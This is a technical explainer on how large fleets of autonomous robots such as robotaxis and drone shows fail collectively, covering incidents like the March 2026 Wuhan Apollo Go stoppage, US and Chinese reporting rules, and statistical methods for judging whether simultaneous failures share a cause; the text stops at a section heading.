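# Collective failures in large fleets of autonomous robots: how to analyse and assure against them

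## Fleets, swarms and what makes a failure collective

Occasionally a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) stops in a traffic lane and cannot go on. Other drivers steer around it until the company sends someone to fetch it. If a hundred robotaxis stop in one city at the same time, they can block its main roads, holding up buses and fire engines, and the company won't have enough people to fetch them all at once. Yet each car may have done what its designers intended, which is to stop when it cannot confirm that driving on is safe. Something similar happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when many cars of Baidu's Apollo Go service stalled on the roads and police suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

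Engineers have long experience of testing machines one at a time, but machines that share roads, airspace, software or support staff can fail as a group even when each has passed its own tests. A collective failure is a harmful state of the group that nobody could predict by adding up independent failures of its members.

### Fleets, swarms and emergence

A fleet is many robots run by one operator, usually with the same software and shared support, whether or not the robots coordinate. A swarm is a group of robots whose joint task depends on their coordination, through local rules or a common plan. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, form a fleet but not a swarm, since no car needs another to finish its trip. Four hundred drones that draw a bird in the night sky are both a fleet and a swarm.

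In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) found no agreed definition of a swarm, and they use the drone show as their disputed case. Engineers tend to count it as a swarm because the coordination succeeds, while biologists and psychologists tend not to because they look at how the pattern came about. Vega and Nowzari lean towards the biologists, arguing that whether a group is a swarm depends on the process behind its behaviour, not on the behaviour alone.

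The wider definition is more useful for safety work, since a drone show can fail as a group whatever it is called. But the process that produces the group's behaviour still matters. Vega and Nowzari describe six agents that circle at constant speed. An observer who sees only their positions can compute the average speed and the roundness of the ring and conclude that the group is "milling", but cannot tell whether each agent is chasing the one ahead or replaying a stored path. Someone analysing failures needs to know which, because the two can fail differently. Losing one agent may break up a chase but not affect agents replaying stored paths. If every agent has the wrong time, the stored paths all go wrong together, though the same error may not affect a chase.

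Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions and that no single robot's program specifies. Vega and Nowzari borrow three grades of emergence from the philosopher Mark Bedau. In nominal emergence, the link from parts to whole is plain, as in a clock. In weak emergence, as in a flock of starlings, the whole clearly comes from the parts, but the mechanics in between are unclear. In strong emergence, nobody can reduce the whole to its parts, and consciousness is the usual candidate. Robot swarms show weak emergence. Designers cannot simply forbid it because, Vega and Nowzari argue, a system without weakly emergent properties is probably too inflexible for unknown surroundings.

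Emergence and collective failure only partly overlap. A flock of starlings is emergent but harmless, and a collective failure can occur without any interaction between robots, as when a bad map update halts every car in a city.

### Testing for independence

To apply the definition, an analyst has to specify the harmful group state exactly. Vega and Nowzari's formalism helps by condensing the positions of all the robots into a few measurable "information markers", such as average speed, and defining a group behaviour as a range of marker values. For robotaxis, the marker could be the number of cars stopped in traffic lanes across a city, and the harmful state could be ten or more such cars.

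The test for a collective failure is whether independent failures at the known individual rate would produce the event. Failures are independent if one car stopping doesn't make another more or less likely to stop.

Suppose a city has n cars, each of which makes a blocking stop r times an hour and then stands for d hours on average. If the stops are independent, the number of cars standing at any moment follows, to a good approximation, a Poisson distribution with mean m = n × r × d. The chance of finding exactly k of them is

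P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

New stops occur n × r times an hour, and a new stop brings the number of stopped cars to k only if k − 1 are already stopped. So the number rises to k about n × r × P(k − 1) times an hour.

*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's count of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco in September 2026. The table starts from 1,200 cars. It uses stop rates invented for the example and assumes that stops last 15 minutes on average.

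| Cars in the city | One car makes a blocking stop every | Average number standing | Ten stand at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 500 hours | 0.6 | once in about 3,100 years |
| 6,000 | 500 hours | 3 | once in about 31 hours |
| 1,200 | 50 hours | 6 | more than once an hour |

With the figures in the top row, ten stopped cars are strong evidence that something connects them. A hundred would leave no real doubt, since the chance of finding exactly that many unconnected stops at a given moment is around 10^(−180). But if the fleet is five times larger, or each car is ten times less reliable, ten stopped cars are routine. They may still be a serious nuisance, but they are not a collective failure. A threshold that an analyst set for a small fleet will therefore raise false alarms in a large one.

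Independent failures and failures with a shared cause need different remedies. If cars stop independently of one another, making each car stop half as often halves the average number stopped at any time. But improving each car's driving won't prevent a server outage from stopping the whole fleet if every car depends on that server.

The test needs an individual rate measured on ordinary days, because a rate that includes the suspicious event will make that event look normal. Rates also vary with the hour and the weather, so stops cluster more than the formula predicts. Comparing the result from the overall rate with the result from the rate for similar weather indicates how much of the cluster the weather explains.

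Small numbers of simultaneous failures are harder to interpret. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* recounts that during heavy rain in San Francisco that day, one Waymo car blocked a flooded junction and another was out of action elsewhere in the city. In the table's top row, two or more cars are standing about 12% of the time, so the count alone is unremarkable, even though the flooding was a shared condition. A low count therefore cannot rule out a connection between failures, although a high count can establish one.

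### Present fleet sizes

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the newest figure for Waymo's whole driverless fleet, 4,488 vehicles in November. In October the fleet had about 4,000 vehicles, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. This is the fivefold growth shown in the table, though spread over many cities. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which looks unlikely given the November figure.

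The number of cars in one city matters more than the total, because cars in different cities cannot block the same street. After San Francisco, Herger lists more than 900 cars in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and more than 300 in Austin, down to about 50 in Houston. The cars are also busy, with 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

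Two Chinese operators publish robotaxi counts in their quarterly results. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026) reports 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026) reports more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, in a fleet of about 4,100 self-driving vehicles that also includes buses and street sweepers.

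The size of Apollo Go's fleet is harder to estimate. Caixin Global reported that it had over 1,000 cars in Wuhan alone in late 2024. Baidu's latest results give distance rather than fleet size. According to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), the cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, and the service had a presence in 30 cities. If each car drove as far as Waymo's did in February 2026, that distance would take about 1,200 cars; if they drove less, the fleet is larger. Wuhan may contribute little to the distance at present. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Baidu suspended commercial rides across the city after the March stoppage and was running road tests there in November to prepare a staged return.

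Drone fleets have no comparable running count. A show company assembles its fleet for one evening, with sizes ranging from a few hundred aircraft to more than ten thousand in the largest Chinese displays. Armed forces seldom publish how many drones they fly as one coordinated group, which is the relevant figure here.

### What ties a group together

How a group can fail depends on what connects its members, and four arrangements cover most of the cases.

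Each robotaxi plans its own route and treats the others much as it treats any traffic, but they share software, maps, a mobile network and the people who answer when a car needs help. A whole fleet can therefore share a defect. In November, Waymo recalled every vehicle it had after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A shared defect can still cause separate failures. If one car enters a closed lane in May and another in August, a count of incidents will show nothing unusual. The same defect could cause a collective failure if a dozen cars entered the same closed lane within minutes.

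In a drone show, a designer plans every path beforehand, and each drone follows its own path using a shared clock and a shared position reference. An error in the plan or the reference can therefore displace the whole formation. The drones typically do not detect one another and rely on the plan to keep them apart, so if one strays, its neighbours will not move out of its way.

A swarm with local rules has no such script. Each robot responds to what it senses nearby or hears from its neighbours, and the group's pattern emerges from these responses. Losing a robot often does little harm, which is much of the attraction. The danger is that the robots influence one another, so wrong information spreads through the same channel as useful information, and just as easily.

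Groups of armed robots may combine all of these. A dozen attack drones can run the same software, set out on planned routes and keep their spacing by local rules. An opponent is also trying to make them fail, and may jam a signal they all need or take control of one of them. Engineers call a robot a Byzantine member if it may send false or inconsistent information, either through a fault or because an opponent controls it.

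Across these arrangements, five mechanisms can turn individual trouble into group trouble:

- In a common-cause failure, several robots fail together because of one shared fault, input, service or condition.
- A shared resource overloads when many robots need it at once, although each robot's own demand is modest.
- A disturbance grows as it passes from one vehicle to the next, so that light braking at the front becomes a hard stop further back; a line of vehicles in which disturbances shrink instead has string stability.
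- Robots block one another in a deadlock, a state in which each waits for another to move, so none does.
- Faulty members mislead healthy ones, often through a partial failure, meaning a fault that leaves a robot active enough to influence the others wrongly.

One mechanism can set off another. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, for example, a condition shared by many cars led them to overload the people who help them. An analyst who stops at the first mechanism that fits may fix only part of the problem.

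### Safe for one car, unsafe for a hundred

The usual protections for a single automated vehicle can cause problems when many vehicles use them at once. A vehicle that cannot continue its trip is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. For one car with a failing sensor, stopping is almost always better than driving on. But it minimises only the risk to that car and the people around it. If a hundred cars each reach a minimal risk condition, together they can block the way to a hospital.

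An autonomous car can usually ask for help from remote assistants, who answer its questions without driving it. Waymo's company post *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) describes how this works. The car sends a specific request, a person replies with advice, and the driving system uses the advice or rejects it. Nobody watches the cars continuously. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars. That ratio works because cars seldom ask for help and do so at different times. It therefore depends on the requests being independent, and a shared cause can make many cars ask at once.

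A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Arguing that a fleet is acceptably safe because each vehicle is acceptably safe relies on the assumption that the vehicles fail independently, and that assumption also needs evidence.

### What a crash rate leaves out

Operators usually summarise safety as crashes per million miles. This rate is reasonable for comparing a robotaxi with a human driver, but it cannot show a collective failure.

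According to Waymo's February figures, its 3,000 cars drove over four million miles a week, or about eight miles per car per hour averaged over day and night. If a hundred of them blocked a city for two hours without hitting anything, the fleet would lose about 1,600 miles that week, and its weekly crash rate would change by 0.04%. If the blockage caused two minor collisions, the rate would rise by 0.5 crashes per million miles for the week and by about 0.01 for the year. In both cases, the crash rate would leave out any ambulance that could not get through.

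Averaging also discards when and where failures happen. Over the same mileage, a hundred stops spread across a hundred days give the same average as a hundred stops in one evening, but only the latter can block traffic across a city. Driving more miles makes the average more precise but does not recover the lost information.

In November 2026, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Federal recalls followed within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo and the regulator can both be right, because a low average crash rate over all roads is compatible with a serious fault that appears only under one rare condition. When every car has the same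 fault, that condition can affect many of them at once. To find out whether it has, an analyst needs the time, place and duration of each stop, including stops without a collision.

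## Collecting the incident record and judging what it can show

No public source in the United States lists the time, place and duration of every robotaxi stoppage, so an analyst has to assemble the record from crash reports, stoppage reports, recall filings, accident investigations and city emergency logs. Different bodies collect these for their own purposes, none of which is to detect collective failures.

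### Crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules, which run from 16 June 2025 until April 2028. An operator has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an air bag or ends in a tow. A less serious crash goes into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something.

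NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so an incident that involves a tow counts only if there was also an impact. A hundred robotaxis could therefore block a city for two hours, and all need towing, without the operator having to report it to NHTSA.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, the cars got stuck near the Presidio, a park in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing. Nobody was hurt. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reported that the mayor contacted the state about Waymo's part in the jam. Yet the only event that evening that might meet the federal definition is a car catching fire after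 driving over fireworks.

A blockage can still enter the federal record if it leads to a crash, because the order also covers a vehicle that contributes to someone else's collision. If a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the robotaxi's operator must report the crash, provided the automated driving system was active at some point in the preceding 30 seconds. A crash that happens a minute after the system shuts down falls outside the order.

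Operators may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Analysts need these fields to find a shared cause. Without the version, for example, they cannot tell whether ten crashes involved the same software.

Earlier versions of the order required a company to confirm when it had no new or updated incidents in a month. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency dropped this requirement, among other cuts that lowered the estimated paperwork from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. A month with no reports can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, so a drop in the count after June 2025 may come from the new rules rather than better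 driving.

### California's stoppage reports

In 2023 SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, and other city bodies complained that state reporting rules left "large gaps" in what anyone knew about driverless cars. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, responded with a new measure, the stoppage event, in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A stoppage event occurs when a car has stopped, cannot proceed without outside help, and stays there for a set time. Outside help includes advice from a remote assistant. Waiting at a red light does not count, but if a car stops at a light and then gets stuck, the time is measured from when it first stopped.

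The commission requires monthly fleet totals and averages for stops of 30 seconds or more, and individual reports for stops of two minutes or more. "Stoppage event" usually means a stop of two minutes or more.

An individual report gives the car's identity, its coordinates, and the times the stop began and ended. The operator also has to say whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a junction, a bus or tram, or an emergency vehicle, and when any staff set out and arrived. From the start and end times, an analyst can work out how many cars were stopped at any moment and compare that with the number expected if the stops were independent. The monthly averages can't be used for this because they don't show when each stop happened.

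The commission's minimum list of fields doesn't include the cause of the stop, although its staff had proposed a written description of each stop. It doesn't include the software version either. Operators file the reports quarterly, a month after the quarter ends, so they need not report a stop on 1 January until 1 May.

It is also unclear which empty cars the rule covers. Individual reports are for cars in passenger service, including those waiting for a rider or driving to one. But during a mass failure an operator may suspend rides and call its cars back to the depot, and a car that gets stuck on the way may not count. This could leave out many stops, since Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, according to Hubbard.

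The definition was a compromise. The commission's staff wanted a report whenever a car reached a minimal risk condition, and San Francisco saw value in reporting every call for remote assistance. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox wanted to report only the stops that ended with someone fetching the car. In a filing of 30 January, Waymo (2026) repeated its objection that nobody can be certain, without expert review of each stop, that the car needed the help it received. It added that the count can include cars held up by congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle.

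This is a fair objection to using the count to measure fault. It matters less for collective failure, since a stationary car takes up a lane whatever the reason. Overcounting by the same proportion every day would not spoil a comparison between a bad day and an ordinary one, but the overcount is probably largest on the days that matter most, because a citywide traffic jam produces more long stops of every kind.

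This series also has a break. For the first quarter of 2025, operators reported every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help. The narrower definition applied from 1 April, so the count should have fallen even if the cars behaved as before.

A second state agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), now collects data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from driving reliably. A working car waiting for an overloaded remote assistant has not malfunctioned, so an analyst should look for it among the immobilised vehicles.

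### Recalls, investigations and city logs

A recall filing describes a defect, counts the vehicles that share it and dates the remedy. It can cover a fault that has never caused a crash. Waymo's recall of December 2025, for example, was issued because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and Waymo reported no collisions. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began checking in November 2026 whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo gave for having the new software fully in place. This doesn't prove that the remedy failed, since the later period was nearly a year long and the fleet was growing, but an analyst should treat the remedy date in a filing as a claim to check.

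Recall filings seldom help with timing because they describe the defect, not when each car showed it. NHTSA's planned rules on driving behaviour may not provide that information either. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency's head wants tests that let a manufacturer determine whether "the vehicle meets the requirements", so the tests would still assess vehicles individually.

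Accident investigators study far fewer events but in much more depth. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined one of the school-bus incidents and found that the car had relied on wrong information from a remote assistant, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Neither a crash count nor a stoppage report would have revealed that. Most of what outsiders know about the drone-show accidents in Melbourne and Orlando also comes from official investigations. But investigators usually pick cases because they are serious or instructive, so their reports cannot show how often such incidents happen.

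City emergency logs record the effects on other people, which operators often cannot see. After the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo knew of two occasions when emergency crews had moved its cars by hand. SFMTA and the city's emergency services listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department, along with long waits for 911 dispatchers. The two counts are compatible, because a fire engine can lose time without anyone moving a car. The city also admitted that its records could not give a comprehensive view. Few people have time to write log entries during a large emergency.

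Complaints from the public have a similar weakness. An earlier SFMTA filing cited almost 600 incidents of street interference reported by residents and city workers. Such reports are useful for learning what kinds of trouble occur, but their total depends on how many people noticed a problem and reported it.

### The dispute over disclosure

Much of the data that would help most is not public. When the blackout came up at a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo gave neither the number of stalled cars nor a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed that its stoppage data were confidential. Three weeks later it reported 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area, but said it was keeping its confidentiality claim over its quarterly reports and all other data.

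Waymo's regular report for that quarter was due two days after the release, so the regulator was about to receive the stoppage data anyway. The dispute was over whether anyone else would see the data. The commission had left that question open when it created the measure, and it was still reviewing Waymo's confidentiality claims for the second quarter of 2026 as of the latest update to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, in August.

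In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff step in to help a car, and all seven declined to say.

In the CPUC proceeding, Waymo and an industry association warned that figures on routine events could mislead the public. A raw count of help requests could do so, because it would mix quick confirmations with cars that were stuck. Publishing the counts by type of request would solve most of that problem. San Francisco argued that the precise locations of incidents should be public, and the city's taxi workers pointed out that a driverless car has no driver whose privacy needs protecting.

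Waymo hasn't published the number of stoppage events on a normal Saturday in the same streets, so nobody outside the company can compare the blackout figure with an ordinary day. An outside analyst can still calculate how high the ordinary rate would have to be for the blackout figure to be unremarkable, and then judge whether a taxi service could run with that many stops.

### A coding sheet for incidents

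Because the sources differ so much, it helps to enter every incident on the same sheet. The last column of the table shows the sheet filled in for the events of 4 July.

| Field | What to record | San Francisco, 4 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | Robots affected, and robots exposed to the same conditions | Dozens stuck; number in the area unknown |
| Spacing in time | Start and end of each stop or fault | After the fireworks; individual times unknown |
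| Spacing in place | Coordinates, and the roads or airspace blocked | Near the Presidio and Crissy Field |
| Shared components | Software version, map, network, support staff, power supply, road | Same operator, same crowded roads; software version unknown |
| First event | Earliest departure from normal, and the source for it | Heavy traffic after the display |
| Spread | Order in which other robots followed, and what linked them | Some ran out of power; unknown whether they trapped others |
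| How it ended | Who or what freed each robot, and when the last one cleared | Tow trucks took some; unknown for the rest |

A blank cell doesn't show whether the answer is "unknown" or "none". In this case the missing times matter most, because they could show whether the robotaxis were caught one by one in an existing jam, or whether several stopped before the traffic did and so may have helped to cause it. The number of cars in the area would also help, since thirty stuck cars out of forty suggest a different problem from thirty out of three hundred.

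Before reading the reports, the analyst should decide which stops belong to one incident, for instance those within 30 minutes and two kilometres of each other. Drawing the boundary after seeing the cluster can make a coincidence look like a pattern. Repeating the analysis with a window twice as wide is a useful check, because a conclusion that changes with the window is weak. The same stopped car may appear in a stoppage report, a 911 log and a newspaper, so the analyst has to match entries by vehicle and time before counting them.

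Analysts can easily misidentify the first event in an incident because the first report often comes much later. In the December blackout, Waymo detected dark traffic lights from about noon, but its cars' requests for help did not rise far above normal until about 5 pm. Someone coding the incident from the evening news would have missed the first five hours, when the cars were still handling the outage.

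### Counting the right exposures

Once the incidents are recorded, the next step is to estimate how likely a failure is. If the hazard is a blackout, the relevant sample size is the number of blackouts, not the number of miles driven.

Suppose that failure means ten or more cars blocking traffic lanes at once during a blackout. Each blackout is then one trial. If the chance of failure in a blackout is p, and the blackouts are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

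p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With five blackouts and no failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. A fleet that fails in 45% of blackouts would still get through five in a row about one time in twenty. The bound falls below 10% after 29 blackouts without a failure, and below 1% after 299.

Ordinary driving doesn't change this. If a certain kind of failure never occurred in Waymo's 1.5 million California rides in September 2026, the same formula would give a chance of at most about two in a million per ride, assuming that rides are independent. But that bound applies only to the conditions of those rides, so if none took place during a blackout, they add nothing to the five trials.

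It is also tempting to count each car in a blackout as a separate trial. Cars in the same blackout share the same dark streets and the same remote assistants, so their outcomes are correlated. If N cars come in groups of m, and the correlation between cars in a group is ρ, they tell an analyst as much about the average car's chance of getting stuck as this number of independent cars:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

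Five blackouts with 200 cars in each give a sample of 1,000 cars. If ρ, the correlation between cars in the same blackout, is 0, this sample provides as much information as 1,000 independent cars. If ρ is 0.1, it provides as much as about 48, and if ρ is 1, as much as five. The sample for judging whether the fleet as a whole fails is five blackouts, whatever the value of ρ.

The blackouts have to be independent and reasonably alike. Two outages in one storm, with the same assistants on duty, are closer to one trial than two. A blackout at 4 am with 50 cars on the road is weak evidence about one at 5 pm with several hundred, and older trials become less informative each year as the fleet grows.

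Software changes raise the same difficulty. Since December 2025 Waymo has added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. Earlier blackouts happened before the cars had these features. Strictly, the count of blackouts for the new system starts at zero, and with no blackouts observed, the upper bound on the probability of failure in a blackout is 100%.

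A Bayesian calculation can include what the designers know about their own changes. It starts from a prior, which is a judgement of how likely each value of p was before the trials. If the prior treats every value as equally likely, five blackouts without a failure give an upper bound of 39%, hardly better than the earlier bound. A much lower bound needs a prior that already favours small values of p. That prior has to come from design reviews, simulations and drills, which other people can inspect, and ordinary mileage cannot replace them.

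The number of trials is hard to find. Operators don't have to report a blackout in which nothing went wrong, so the successes are missing from all the sources above. An analyst can list blackouts from the electricity company's outage records, or storms from weather archives, and then check the stoppage reports for each date. Starting from news coverage would make failures look too common, because uneventful blackouts rarely make the news.

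Even a complete list may leave a wide range of plausible values for p, the probability of failure in a blackout. With one failure in five blackouts, the 95% lower bound on p is about 1% and the 95% upper bound is about 66%. In a city with two blackouts a year, those bounds correspond to about one failure every 50 years and more than one failure a year.

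## Tracing simultaneous failures to a shared cause

A count of stopped cars can show that the stops are connected, but not what connects them. To find the connection, an analyst needs a list of everything the robots in the fleet have in common. The list is best written before any incident, because afterwards an analyst can easily settle on the first shared item that fits.

### Listing what the robots share

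For each item, the analyst asks what the robots would do if it disappeared and what they would do if it were wrong. The table gives plausible answers for a robotaxi fleet.

| Shared item | If it disappears or fails outright | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | The program crashes and cars stop mid-trip | Every car misjudges the same rare scene |
| Map | Cars stay out of the area | Cars enter a closed road |
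| Cloud service | Cars wait for instructions that never come | Cars all follow the same bad instruction |
| Mobile network | Remote assistants can't see or answer | Late video leads to advice about a scene that has changed |
| Satellite positioning | Cars rely on their other sensors | Every car's position shifts by the same amount |
| Weather | Conditions exceed the cars' limits, so all stop | Cars misjudge the depth of a flood |
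| Operating rules | No rule fits, so every car stops and asks | One rule sends every car to the same street |

The causes in the two columns leave different traces in the incident record. A car usually detects the loss of a service and stops, so an outage tends to produce a cluster of stops within minutes. Cars seldom detect errors in their maps, so a car with a wrong map drives on until it reaches the place where the error matters, and the record may then show scattered incidents over several weeks.

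Some of these failures have already occurred. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service over a map fault in August 2024. A Waymo recall filing from May, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system had this weakness. Wind can affect many drones at once, as happened at a show in Melbourne, and an opponent can deliberately create a shared cause by jamming a signal.

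The items on the list have dependencies of their own. Two mobile networks that run through the same cable can fail together, and a backup server is useless if the cars can find its address only through the failed server. The analyst should trace each chain of dependencies until it reaches something outside the operator's control, such as the power grid.

The operator also needs to know which robots have what in common. During an update, some cars run the new software and others the old, so the operator has to record the version each car was running at the time of an incident. Where it is safe, the operator can test a suspected cause, for example by cutting the network to ten cars on a closed track and recording how soon each one stops and whether it leaves the lane first.

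### The beta-factor model

Once an analyst knows that a shared cause exists, the beta-factor model gives a rough idea of how much it matters. Karl Fleming, a reliability engineer, introduced it in 1975 for backup equipment in nuclear power stations. It splits each robot's failure probability p into two parts. A share β comes from causes that strike the robot's companions too, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect it alone. The probability that two given robots fail in the same hour is then approximately

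β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With p = 10⁻⁴ per hour and β = 0.05, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁹. If the robots failed independently, the probability of both failing would be p², or 10⁻⁸. A shared cause behind one failure in twenty therefore makes a double failure about 500 times more likely.

The difference grows with the size of the group. In the earlier example of 1,200 cars that each make a blocking stop every 500 hours, ten would stop at the same time by chance alone about once in 3,100 years. With β = 0.05, a shared cause stops all 1,200 at a rate of 0.05 / 500 per hour, or once every 14 months. Even with β = 0.001, this happens about once in 57 years.

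Making the cars more reliable may not reduce the risk of a mass stoppage. If engineers remove half of each car's failures, but only ones that affect a single car, then p halves, β doubles and β × p stays the same. The fleet would still look twice as reliable in the monthly totals.

β is hard to estimate. The 1,200 cars in the example make about 21,000 independent stops a year. One event that stops the whole fleet adds 1,200 more, which gives an estimate of about 5%, while a year without such an event gives an estimate of zero. One event in a year is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one in 40 years to more than five a year, and so with a β anywhere from 0.1% to 24%. As in the blackout example, recording more ordinary stops would hardly narrow that range.

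The model also assumes that a shared cause affects every robot. That is reasonable for three pumps in one room but often wrong for a fleet spread across a city. In a refinement called the binomial failure rate model, each shared shock stops each robot with some probability q. If a shock reaches 1,000 cars and q is 0.1, about 100 of them stop. The operator can then estimate how often shocks occur and the share of robots each one stops, and can reduce either.

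### A hundred cars in Wuhan

Wuhan police received the first reports of stationary Apollo Go cars at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. The doors opened, but heavy traffic made some passengers reluctant to get out, and local media reported that some sat in the cars for nearly two hours. Police said that nobody was hurt, although videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind, as Wang reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026).

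The only official finding on the cause is a suspected "system failure", which police reported within hours. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation, according to FintecDaily. By late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), and Baidu still had not done so in September.

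Most unofficial accounts blame a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers. Wang describes a passenger on an elevated ring road who heard an automated message about a "network issue" after about 30 minutes. Wang also quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped where they were, but it cites no source.

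This explanation is plausible but unproven. According to FintecDaily, another passenger's screen reported a fault in the driving system, but customer service then told the passenger that the network had failed. Neither message is strong evidence, since a car that can't reach its server may be unable to identify the cause. "Network" could also mean a mobile operator's masts, Baidu's own servers or the software that links the two, and each would need a different remedy.

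Baidu could narrow down the cause by comparing the cars that stopped with those that kept going. It had more than 1,000 cars in the city in late 2024, so many may have kept driving, and any explanation has to cover why they did. Suppose that 1,000 cars were split evenly between two mobile operators, and that 95 of the 100 cars that stopped used the first. Then 19% of the cars on the first network stopped, against 1% on the second, and the first network would be the leading candidate for the cause. If the two percentages were equal, the analyst would look for a cause in something both groups depended on. The same comparison works for software versions, districts and server regions.

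### What regulators did after Wuhan

The stoppage affected the whole Chinese industry. In April, three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own operations, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Regulators also stopped issuing permits, so companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to another city. The freeze applied to Baidu's competitors too, although their existing services continued.

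The permit freeze lasted about three months. The industry-wide review ended in late June, and by 24 July some cities were gradually issuing permits again, as The Star reported. One of the first went to Momenta, which planned trials in Shenzhen. The authorities lifted the freeze without telling the public what had gone wrong, so outsiders can't judge whether the review dealt with the cause.

Accounts of Apollo Go's return to Wuhan differ. On 3 August 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could book cars again in three districts. FintecDaily found completed rides in one district and long waits without a car in another. 虎嗅网 reported that the cars were still doing preparatory road tests in November. The August rides may have been a small trial, but none of these accounts confirms this.

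China has also adopted its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Regulators circulated a draft in February, before the Wuhan stoppage, so the stoppage cannot have prompted the standard, though it may have influenced the final text. According to 凤凰网, the version that drafters finished in June requires a car to cope using only its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance.

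Such a rule would help if the Wuhan cars froze because they were waiting for a server. It would help less if they noticed the lost connection and then stopped in their lanes, because that is also an onboard decision. Pulling over to the roadside, as Zhu recommended, would be a better response. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists requirements for when and how a vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition. None of the listed requirements limits how many vehicles may do so at once.

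### Two drones and one crane

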